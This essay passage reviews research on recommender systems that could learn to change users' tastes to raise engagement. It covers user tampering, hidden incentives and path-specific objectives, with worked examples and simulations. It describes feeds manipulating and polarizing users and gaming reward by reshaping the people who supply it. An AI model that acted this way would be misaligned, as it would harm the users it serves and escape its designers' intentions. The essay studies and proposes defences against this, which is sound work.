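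The comparison with print works best for a model trained only to predict text. Such a model may change its readers a great deal, but its effects on them don't influence its training. The comparison is weaker once developers train the model on people's ratings. Farrell and colleagues mention this training, but treat it as one more way in which models rely on human judgment. Shalizi concedes in a footnote that the target of this training is, to some extent, a different distribution of text from the one in the training data. A card catalog that someone reordered every night to increase borrowing would still connect readers with other minds, but it would also have an objective that readers might never notice.

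Farrell and Shalizi are right that adjusting a model's parameters differs from the model optimizing on its own. But Kenton and colleagues observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It makes little difference to a reader whether angry stories come first because a program searched for them tonight or because training favored them last week. The timing matters more over longer periods. Farrell and Shalizi point out that the largest language models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals, while the models that match posts and advertisements to users are much cheaper and can change much faster.

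Calling AI a tool attributes its objective to the tool's owner, but there is still an objective. In Margaryan's account, a tool serves the purposes of the person using it, as a hammer does. But when a woman opens a social media app to see her sister's photographs, the company is also using the app on her to increase viewing time, an objective she did not choose. Farrell and Shalizi write that Silicon Valley has replaced several older institutions, including general forums of public debate, with the optimization of "a function that weights the leadership's goals and objectives".

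The owner doesn't fully control the objective either. Managers choose a number, and training raises it, sometimes in ways they never thought of. Farrell and Shalizi cite Nguyen's example of researchers at Netflix who tried to train generative systems to make good art by maximizing hours of engagement. A system could achieve very high engagement with shows that none of the researchers would call good. An editor who runs a cruel story to sell papers has at least read it, whereas a manager who sets a feed to maximize viewing time may never find out what it showed people to keep them watching.

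## Why long-term engagement rewards changing the user

Russell argues that a feed can get more clicks by changing its users than by showing them what they already like. Whether training rewards this depends on what the company measures and for how long.

### How a feed picks posts

Most large feeds draw up a short list of posts, predict how the user will react to each, and sort the list by a score. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) outlines these stages for video platforms such as YouTube. X, formerly Twitter, describes them in more detail in the notes to its published For You code (X, 2026).

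When someone opens that feed, the software gathers recent posts from accounts she follows and adds posts by strangers. It finds the strangers' posts with two neural networks. One turns her history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for every post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. It then removes posts that she has already seen, that are too old, or that come from accounts she has blocked.

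Next, a larger network reads her record of likes, replies and shares and estimates how likely she is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways. These include liking it, replying, lingering over it, following its author, marking it "not interested" and reporting it. The software combines the estimates into one score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

P is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, the software shows the highest-scoring posts.

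The weights given to different reactions strongly affect which posts rank highest. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses a file from an earlier release of Twitter's code in which a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. If 10% of readers would like a post and 1% would reply to it, the post scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32 on those reactions alone. A post that 2% would like and 3% would reply to scores 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry.

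The software records what the user does, and the company trains the next version on these records. YouTube's ranking system trains continuously on the past few days of activity. It also occasionally moves a random video to the top, which provides data on videos it would otherwise have ranked lower.

This loop can make a brief influence last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behavior the campaign prompted and changed the mix of categories it showed, so users' engagement stayed different after the campaign ended.

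### Which platforms train for the long term

All 15 of X's predictions concern a user's reactions to a post, not whether she will come back next month. This is typical. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train a model to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then show the item with the highest predicted chance. But several companies have published work on systems that also count later behavior.

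YouTube has the longest public record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 recommender that used reinforcement learning to choose among roughly a million videos. It only affected which videos entered the ranking stage, and YouTube judged it by how long people watched. The system that Wu and colleagues describe does the ranking itself. YouTube launched it first on the watch page, then on the home page and on Shorts, its feed of brief clips. Its objective is the discounted sum of a measure of user satisfaction, including satisfaction from later visits through other parts of the site. In live tests, the first version beat the previous system by 0.21% on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction, and a refinement added 0.66%.

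Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has tested reinforcement learning designed to increase the long-term value of the relationship between a user and an author. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the method raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% when Kuaishou applied it to a fifth of its short-video feed's users in late 2024.

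Pinterest engineers trained a ranking model to predict whether users would return to images, called pins, that they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest reports further gains in engagement and retention from a method that credits recommendations for what users do afterwards.

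"Long-term" can mean quite different lengths of time. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a system for a video platform that looks ahead only to the end of the current session. Even so, in a test on 40 million users, it produced 15.81% more views of at least ten seconds than a system that considered one step at a time. YouTube's training data covers a few days, so its ranking system can't directly credit a video with a change in someone's tastes that takes six months to appear.

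A company can also pursue long-term engagement without training any model to predict it. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou combined their predictions using formulas with adjustable weights, much like X's. If a company tries several sets of weights and keeps the one that brings most users back after three months, it is optimizing for long-term retention, even though each prediction covers only the short term. The researcher Jonathan Stray says in an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that companies rank by engagement because it is good for long-term retention. Companies publish only some of what they do, so if a company hasn't reported long-term training, that is weak evidence that it doesn't use it.

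Stray adds that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. That is often true, but a person can also return every day to something she wishes she had never started. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends checking by asking users whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it.

### When changing a user pays

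A small example shows when a system gains by changing its user. A user has mixed tastes, and the system shows her one item at each step. She clicks on an item she likes with probability 0.5. The system can instead show her a converting item, such as a clip from a long-running celebrity feud, which she clicks on with probability 0.3. Whether or not she clicks, this item has a 0.5 chance of giving her a permanent taste for the feud, after which she clicks on clips about it with probability 0.8. Assume for now that the system can tell whether she has converted and that she never leaves.

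A short-sighted system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and never shows the converting item.

A long-horizon system also counts later clicks, discounting them by a factor g per step. A user who always clicks with probability c is worth c + cg + cg² + …, which adds up to c/(1 − g). Trying to convert her costs 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 clicks now. If it works, it adds 0.3 clicks at every later step, and because it works half the time, the expected gain is 0.15 clicks per step, starting from the next one. Converting is worthwhile when:

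0.15g/(1 − g) > 0.2

0.15g > 0.2 − 0.2g

0.35g > 0.2

g > 4/7, or about 0.57

To find the total value V of showing the converting item until it works, add the expected click now to the discounted value of what follows. Half the time the user has converted, and half the time the system is back where it started:

V = 0.3 + g × [0.5 × 0.8/(1 − g) + 0.5 × V]

V = (0.3 + 0.1g) / [(1 − g)(1 − 0.5g)]

At g = 0.9, this comes to 0.39/0.055, or about 7.1. Leaving her tastes alone is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5, so converting her is worth over 40% more.

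The system does not have to give future clicks much weight. At g = 4/7, a click four steps from now counts for about a tenth of a click today. But if she were harder to change, and the item converted her one time in twenty instead of one time in two, g would have to exceed 0.93. Annoying her is also a risk. At g = 0.9, trying to convert her would no longer be worthwhile if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of driving her away for good.

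This is a simple example of Russell's predictable users. The new taste need not be bad for her, since the algebra would be the same if the feud were replaced by chess. If she clicked on the converting item with probability 0.6, even a short-sighted system would show it, and any change in her tastes would be drift.

### A path from the recommendation to the reward

Engineers rarely know the probabilities in such an example, but they may know what affects what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to find possible incentives from that knowledge alone. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs with nodes for the system's decision, its score (which they call utility), and other relevant facts. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

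In their example, a recommender chooses which posts to show and is scored on the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks on. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on her opinions if it could affect its score by changing them, apart from the posts' other effects.

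To define this precisely, Everitt and colleagues imagine separating the two paths. The user sees the post that the best policy would choose, but she has the opinions that she would have had after seeing some other post, d. If U is the number of clicks and O her opinions, her clicks in this imaginary case are U(O_d). The incentive exists if, for every best policy, some choice of d gives:

expected U(O_d) ≠ expected U

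This condition can be met even when converting the user would lower the system's total score. In the example of the converting item, let g be 0.5. Showing the liked item gives a total of 1, while trying the converting item once gives 0.3 + 0.65 = 0.95, so the system does better to leave the user alone. But if she could click as usual now and still get the taste that the converting item would have given her, the total would be 0.5 + 0.65 = 1.15. Her taste therefore affects the score, which is enough for an instrumental control incentive in the formal sense.

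Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score. The incentive is impossible without such a path, because either the system can't affect the user's opinions or those opinions can't affect its score. If there is a path, some set of probabilities would create the incentive, though the actual ones might not. When the score counts only the immediate click, no path runs through opinions that change afterwards.

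In an earlier report, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues considered only whether controlling something would help the system. By that standard, a recommender has an incentive to control the opinions users held before they signed up, which it can't do. The newer definition also requires the system to be able to affect the thing in question, and it excludes both those earlier opinions and drift.

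Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing the diagram, and the diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is. A path through users' opinions would look the same whether it added 40% to a platform's clicks or one click in a million.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to feeds that use reinforcement learning. It models recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. The state is a record of how the user has responded to recent recommendations, the action is the next item to show, and the reward is some measure of engagement. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and the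 model gives later rewards less weight.

An example with two students shows what this model leaves out. Alice and Bob recently joined a platform that showed them the same three articles about student politics, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

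Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the interests and opinions that the record doesn't capture. Recommendations may change this hidden variable, and it affects what the user clicks on later, so the diagram contains a path like this:

recommendation → hidden opinions → later clicks → reward

Developers usually don't try to estimate the hidden variable. Training doesn't require an estimate either, because the system can learn that certain sequences of posts get more clicks without representing why.

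They call this problem *user tampering* and define it in two stages. User tampering is learnable if the system can affect the hidden opinions and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make from the same training in a world where its recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which also depends on how a system's behavior would change if its actions had different effects.

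In other cases of reward tampering, a program interferes with how its reward is calculated. Here the calculation stays the same, and each click still counts as one click, but the feed changes the person who clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that because of this difference, several known fixes for reward tampering don't work on feeds.

To see whether a system would actually learn to tamper, they built a simulated feed with three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to one user, received a reward of 1 for each click, and then started again with another user. The discount factor was 0.999, so the last click counted for about 97% as much as the first. The five users started with these probabilities of clicking:

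| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulation also had a rule for polarization. When a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, she tended to become more likely to click on later left-wing posts, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists did not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

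They trained the system by Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates with experience. They then ran the trained system 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, though these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right reversed, while the centrist user got mostly centrist posts throughout. The pattern also appeared with users who were not part of the training.

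A rough calculation shows how changing the user can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, so seven such posts lose about two clicks. If those seven posts raised her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the 0.75 limit, fifteen left-wing posts would then get about eleven clicks instead of six.

Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become polarized by opposing posts, and the algorithm found this rule. The simulation is therefore evidence about algorithms and provides very little evidence about people. If real users can be changed this way, ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that they greatly simplified polarization and that their experiment contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear on a real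 platform.

In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr built on an earlier version of their work and asked what would happen if someone tampered with users on purpose. He trained simulated systems with rewards for polarizing or depolarizing users. He too warns that the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening or even possible with current technology.

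### Whether a real feed could learn to do it

The simulation also made tampering unusually easy to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning because, given enough experience, it provably arrives at the best policy. Large platforms are more likely to use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and has no such guarantee. Deep Q-learning might have settled on a good policy that didn't involve tampering.

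The advantage from tampering was also small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained system with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. The alternative collected similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept leading to tampering even though a nearly equal strategy was available. But the small advantage also suggests that tampering might not emerge on a real platform, where such an advantage is much harder to detect among millions of videos and users whose lives change for other reasons.

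Real systems learn under tighter restrictions. A platform can find out how people react to a video only by showing it to real users. YouTube's ranking model has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, and YouTube trains it on a small slice of traffic, such as 1%. Wu and colleagues also assume that only the video a user clicks on affects her later rewards, so the model gives no credit to a thumbnail that changes her mind without a click.

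Still, a model can reward changes in users even if it can't detect them. For each video, YouTube's model estimates the lift, which is how much more future reward the platform can expect if the user clicks on the video than if she leaves the page. It then ranks videos by the lift multiplied by a measure of how likely she is to click. Suppose that people who watch one clip about the celebrity feud watch many more over the next two days. The estimated lift of such clips rises whether the first one created a new taste or reached people who already had it. The model's inputs include the topic of each video, so it could learn to estimate a high lift for the whole topic without identifying any single clip that gives people a new taste.

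*Impatient Bandits* describes an audio recommender that explicitly aims to build habits. One model predicts whether a listener will briefly try an item, and a second predicts how strong her listening habit with that item will become, which the researchers call "stickiness". The system ranks items by a score that combines the two predictions. Its designers believe that recommendations make people more satisfied in the long run by helping them form such habits, which may well be true. But the score also gives the system an incentive, by design, to recommend items that change what people do.

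The published gains in retention don't show whether feeds have learned to change users' tastes. Average weekly visits could rise either because a feed found more videos for keen gardeners or because it turned casual viewers into gardeners.

### Users who steer the feed

People also adapt to feeds. They skip videos they would enjoy because they don't want many more like them, and newspapers publish guides to "training" an algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) presents evidence that users change their behavior to shape what they will see later. In a model from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on some comedy videos she likes because the clicks would worsen her later recommendations, and both she and the platform are better off.

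If users can steer a feed, an engagement-driven system may have less power over them than the worked example suggests. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user must look to steer it successfully. In his model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. For example, a user might want calm music while she works but also like a singer whose songs distract her. The singer's songs keep her listening longer, so an engagement-maximizing system will recommend them unless she declines them often enough.

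Refusing costs her some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. If the calm music is worth r_b to her and the singer's songs are worth r_a, and other users' behavior pushes the system towards the songs too strongly for milder resistance to work, she will refuse only if her planning horizon is longer than:

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

If the calm music is worth 1 and the songs 0.5, she must look more than two recommendations ahead to steer the system. She must look more than five ahead if the songs are worth 0.8, and more than twenty if they are worth 0.95. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is almost as good as the one she really wants. A user who does not look far enough ahead plays whatever the system offers, and Shirali describes her as aligned to the algorithm's objective.

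Users can steer more easily if they can signal disinterest, even if signaling takes a little effort, such as an extra click. Suppose the songs are worth 0.8, they hold her attention twice as long as the calm music, and signaling reduces her payoff by 0.1. By Shirali's formula, the option to signal shortens the horizon she needs from 5 to 3.5. X already has a "not interested" option and includes the predicted chance that a user will choose it in each post's score, but how much the option helps depends on a weight the user doesn't control.

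*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) says that strategic behavior by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". Even if few individuals bother to act strategically, groups may be able to do so by agreeing to engage with material they want the platform to promote. However, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) finds in a mathematical model that such campaigns can benefit a platform that maximizes engagement, because they increase engagement.

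Shirali's model also assumes that a user's interests stay the same throughout a session and that she knows what she finds rewarding. These assumptions make it a weaker reply to the worry about tampering. The music listener resists because she still wants to work. Once the user in the worked example has come to like the celebrity feud, she has no reason to steer away from it, and any steering she does may help the system find her more clips.

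A user would have to resist recommendations before they changed her tastes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from moving too far from where they started. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly. These users consume less of what the platform offers, and they must notice that a recommendation could change them while they still object to the change.

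## Removing the incentive, and why users still drift

Few users will notice a feed changing their tastes in time to resist, so several researchers have tried to prevent the change through the feed's design. The simplest way is to make the system short-sighted, so that it doesn't rank a post higher for changing what a user will click on next month.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, warn that this protection can fail even if nobody changes the objective. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for an algorithm changing the mix of inputs it later receives. A recommender's inputs are its users, and it can change that mix by altering what they like or who keeps coming back. Such shifts are not always bad. A collision-warning system changes its own data whenever it works, because the collisions it predicted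 don't happen.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behavior would raise the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a system that, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* from one that would not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

If some kinds of users are easier to predict, a recommender scored on accuracy could do better by driving away the users who are harder to predict. That incentive exists whatever the training method. Short-sighted training hides it, but changing the method could reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not act on it, because learning which posts drive people away may be too hard, or improving its predictions may raise its score more.

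Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out what reveals hidden incentives. In one, a program predicts two random numbers at every step, and its error is the squared distance between its predictions and the actual numbers. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The loophole is that predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero at the next step.

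Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A program that predicts zero for both has an average error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes all error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. A short-sighted program should never do this, because it increases the error now and reduces it only later.

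Programs that learned only from their latest error almost never used the loophole. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many programs at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned only from its latest error, but many now used the loophole, especially in large populations with frequent selection. A program that happened to predict above 0.5 soon had lower errors than the others, so the outer loop copied it.

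In the other unit test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more at that step, but cooperating earns one point more at the next step. A short-sighted program should defect, but selection again led many programs to cooperate.

Short-sighted Q-learning sometimes failed this test without any outer loop, cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A program that seldom changes its action usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can therefore credit cooperating now with a reward that came from cooperating earlier. Krueger and colleagues had to choose special starting conditions to get this result, so it doesn't show how often the failure would happen elsewhere. But it shows that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

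### Selection in a simulated news service

The same paper includes a toy news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, the recommender predicts which type of article she will choose and puts it at the top, and she chooses one. Users of her type then become more interested in the top article's topic. They also become more or less likely to use the service, depending on how much that article interested them.

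Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the users. They ran 20 trials with the outer loop, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and 20 matching trials without it. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user.

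An accurate recommender may change its users more than a less accurate one just because it shows them the same topic more often, so it is more informative to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Recommenders under selection changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only recommenders that perform fairly well can respond to the incentive. The 60% figure probably means little outside this simulation, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a company that tested only a weak early version of its feed could miss the problem.

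The result also depended on the settings. It held when the service started with a roughly even mix of users and the mix changed faster than the users' interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program gives up accuracy now to make its users easier to predict, the next program to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the first program.

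In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level without selection. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method did not work in the news simulation. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with selection, users shifted about as fast and as far as before. They think the method doesn't suit this environment because different recommenders make the copies diverge, so the best article for a type of user in one copy may be a poor choice in another. But in the unit tests, the same behavior is best in every copy.

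### A/B testing as an outer loop

Many companies already run a selection loop in the form of A/B tests. A company shows two versions of its product to randomly chosen groups of users, compares the groups on some measure such as viewing time, and keeps the version that does better. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, so we can only infer how far their findings apply to them.

The main similarity is that the company judges each version partly by how it has changed its own users. Suppose engineers trained both versions only on immediate clicks, and version B happens to give people a taste for celebrity feuds in the first two weeks of a test. B then gets more clicks in the next two weeks, and the company keeps it. Users normally stay in the same group for the whole test, so each version benefits from its own influence. Context swapping tries to prevent this.

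But an A/B test usually applies much weaker selection. In the unit tests, failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection, whereas a company may compare two or three versions over several weeks. People also design the versions, often for reasons unrelated to changing users, and noise can hide a small advantage. A single test is therefore unlikely to find an elaborate strategy for changing people. Hundreds of tests over several years are more worrying, because small changes in the same direction could accumulate.

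The length of the test and the choice of measure also matter. A two-week test cannot reward a change in taste that takes three months to improve the score. The toy recommender was scored on accuracy, so it lost nothing when users left. A company that counts total viewing time would lose by driving people away, but if it counted only the average time per active user, it might not notice the loss.

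A company could reassign users to a different version every day, as a form of context swapping. But it would then lose much of its ability to tell whether a version makes people more satisfied over several months.

### Path-specific objectives

Instead of making a system short-sighted, designers can let it count later rewards except those it would earn by changing something they want to protect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few people would trust an engineer to rank every set of beliefs, so it may be better to give the system no reward for influencing them.

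Ordinary training scores an action by all its effects on the reward, including those that come from changing the user. A path-specific objective scores the action as if the protected variable had followed the course it would have taken under some default action. If a is the action, d is the default, and Z is the user's tastes, the two scores are:

ordinary score = expected reward from a, with tastes Z(a)

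path-specific score = expected reward from a, with tastes Z(d)

In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from the decision to the reward that runs through the user's tastes.

In the celebrity feud example, with a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the user's tastes alone was worth 5 clicks, and showing her the converting item until her tastes changed was worth about 7.1. Showing it once gets 0.3 clicks now, but a path-specific objective counts all later clicks as though her tastes had not changed. The score is therefore 0.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8, which is less than 5, so the system leaves her tastes alone.

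Someone must estimate how the user's tastes would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the user under a policy the designers trust, applying a rule for how such tastes usually change, or assuming the tastes stay as they are now.

In another of their examples, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score for the short path assumes that he is still in the way. But the method doesn't stop the agent from taking the short path if he ends up in the river for some other reason, including a random slip by the agent itself.

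A feed trained this way would have no incentive to give a user a taste for feuds, but it would still show her feuds if she acquired the taste anyway.

Farquhar and colleagues also reran the toy news service 100 times. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty, since they consider it fine to build loyalty through good service. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

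Users' interests still changed under a path-specific objective. The simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it repeated the same topics.

Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But they also consider that the content a person finds most interesting, given her present views, might radicalize her. A system could then radicalize her just by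 showing her what interests her, even if it had no incentive to change her views.

The method is also limited in practice because designers must know what causes what, observe at least part of the user's state of mind, and decide what to protect. When effects build up over several steps, designers cannot tell from experiments alone how much of the reward came through the protected variable, so they need further assumptions or a simulation.

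### Drift in a simple model

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a model of drift simple enough to work through by hand. Each user and each item is an arrow of length 1, and a user likes an item more the more closely their arrows point the same way. When she consumes an item, her arrow turns towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it.

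Consider a listener whose liking is 0.87 for folk and 0.50 for jazz. After each folk song, the model multiplies her liking for folk by 1 + η, where η measures how easily she changes, and then rescales both numbers so that their squares again add up to 1. The ratio of jazz to folk therefore falls by a factor of 1 + η with every song. A short-sighted recommender always plays her favorite, folk. If η is 0.1, her tastes change as follows:

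| Folk songs played | Liking for folk | Liking for jazz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The recommender has only played the music the listener already liked best, yet she has nearly lost her taste for jazz. This change is drift because the recommender's objective did not reward it.

In this model, the system doesn't need to find her favorite, because any item she likes at all becomes a favorite with repetition. If it played only jazz, she would come to love jazz. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximizing a user's liking is an almost trivial goal. They also describe what they call *mode collapse*, in which many users' tastes converge on whichever items the system repeats, and the variety among people with similar tastes disappears.

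The model leaves out boredom, which would push tastes the other way, as Dean and Morgenstern note. A real listener might be sick of folk music by the twentieth song.

A system that predicts its users better may also cause more drift. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who sees five items at a time. For many of the items, a click raises her interest and being ignored lowers it. They compared how fast different recommenders drove her interests to extremes:

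- The fastest recommender knew how strongly each item reinforced her interest and chose the most reinforcing ones. This strategy also maximizes clicks over the long run.
- A recommender that knew her current interests exactly and showed her favorites was the next fastest.
- Two recommenders that learned from her clicks, and so had to try unfamiliar items, were slower.
- A recommender that chose at random was the slowest, but it still drove her interests towards extremes.

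Planning ahead sped up the drift, but a short-sighted system with perfect information about its user produced the second-fastest drift. Preventing a system from planning ahead therefore offers limited protection if engineers keep improving its predictions, as almost every company wants them to.

Jiang and colleagues find that exploring other items usually slows the drift toward extremes, though it can speed up the drift by uncovering the most reinforcing items. To prevent extremes altogether, a system could limit how often a user sees any item, but this requires an ever-growing supply of new items. Their "items" can also be whole categories, for which this remedy is much less practical because a platform can always find another clip about a celebrity feud but can't keep inventing new kinds of entertainment.

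Dean and Morgenstern propose choosing at random from a suitable mix of items. If some songs lie slightly to the folk side of the listener's taste and others slightly to the jazz side, the pulls can roughly cancel, and her preferences stay nearly where they began. This requires a varied enough catalog, a good estimate of her original tastes, and a different objective that rewards the system for keeping her preferences stable.

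### Penalizing shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, modify the recommender's objective to penalize changing users. They argue that before releasing a new recommender, a company should estimate how it would change people, then train it to avoid suspicious changes.

To make the estimate, Carroll and colleagues build a model of the user from past records. A platform records which lists of items it showed and what each person chose, but it doesn't observe preferences directly. They therefore assume a rule that people are more likely to choose items that fit their preferences. A neural network estimates a person's current preferences from her history, and the rule turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match what people chose.

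The company can then test a new recommender on the model instead of on real users. The recommender offers a list, the model simulates a choice, and both become part of the history for the next round. After many rounds, the company has a forecast of how people's preferences would develop.

The company can't tell from a forecast alone which changes to worry about. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the forecast with how a person's preferences would develop if she could see all the available content and had full control over her own development. Since nobody can collect such data, they use a recommender that chooses content at random and call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*. They also use a cruder baseline, the person's initial preferences.

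They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The network was trained on 7,500 records of ten steps each and estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rules of preference change. It also predicted the effects of a random recommender that was not in its training data. That test was fairly easy, since half the records came from a recommender that behaved like the random one 80% of the time.

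The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the range of possible preferences, where a system could get more engagement, so Russell's mechanism was part of the setup. Long-horizon training moved most users into one of these regions. Short-sighted training moved them the same way, but less strongly.

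The objective for the penalized versions gave equal weight to three scores: how well the items people chose fitted their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random recommender. The table shows the results for systems that Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated using the true rules of the simulation. Higher numbers mean a better fit, and negative numbers mean the items ran against those preferences.

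| Training | Engagement (current preferences) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than short-sighted training. But the items users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their initial tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would have picked this system, because it scored highest of the four.

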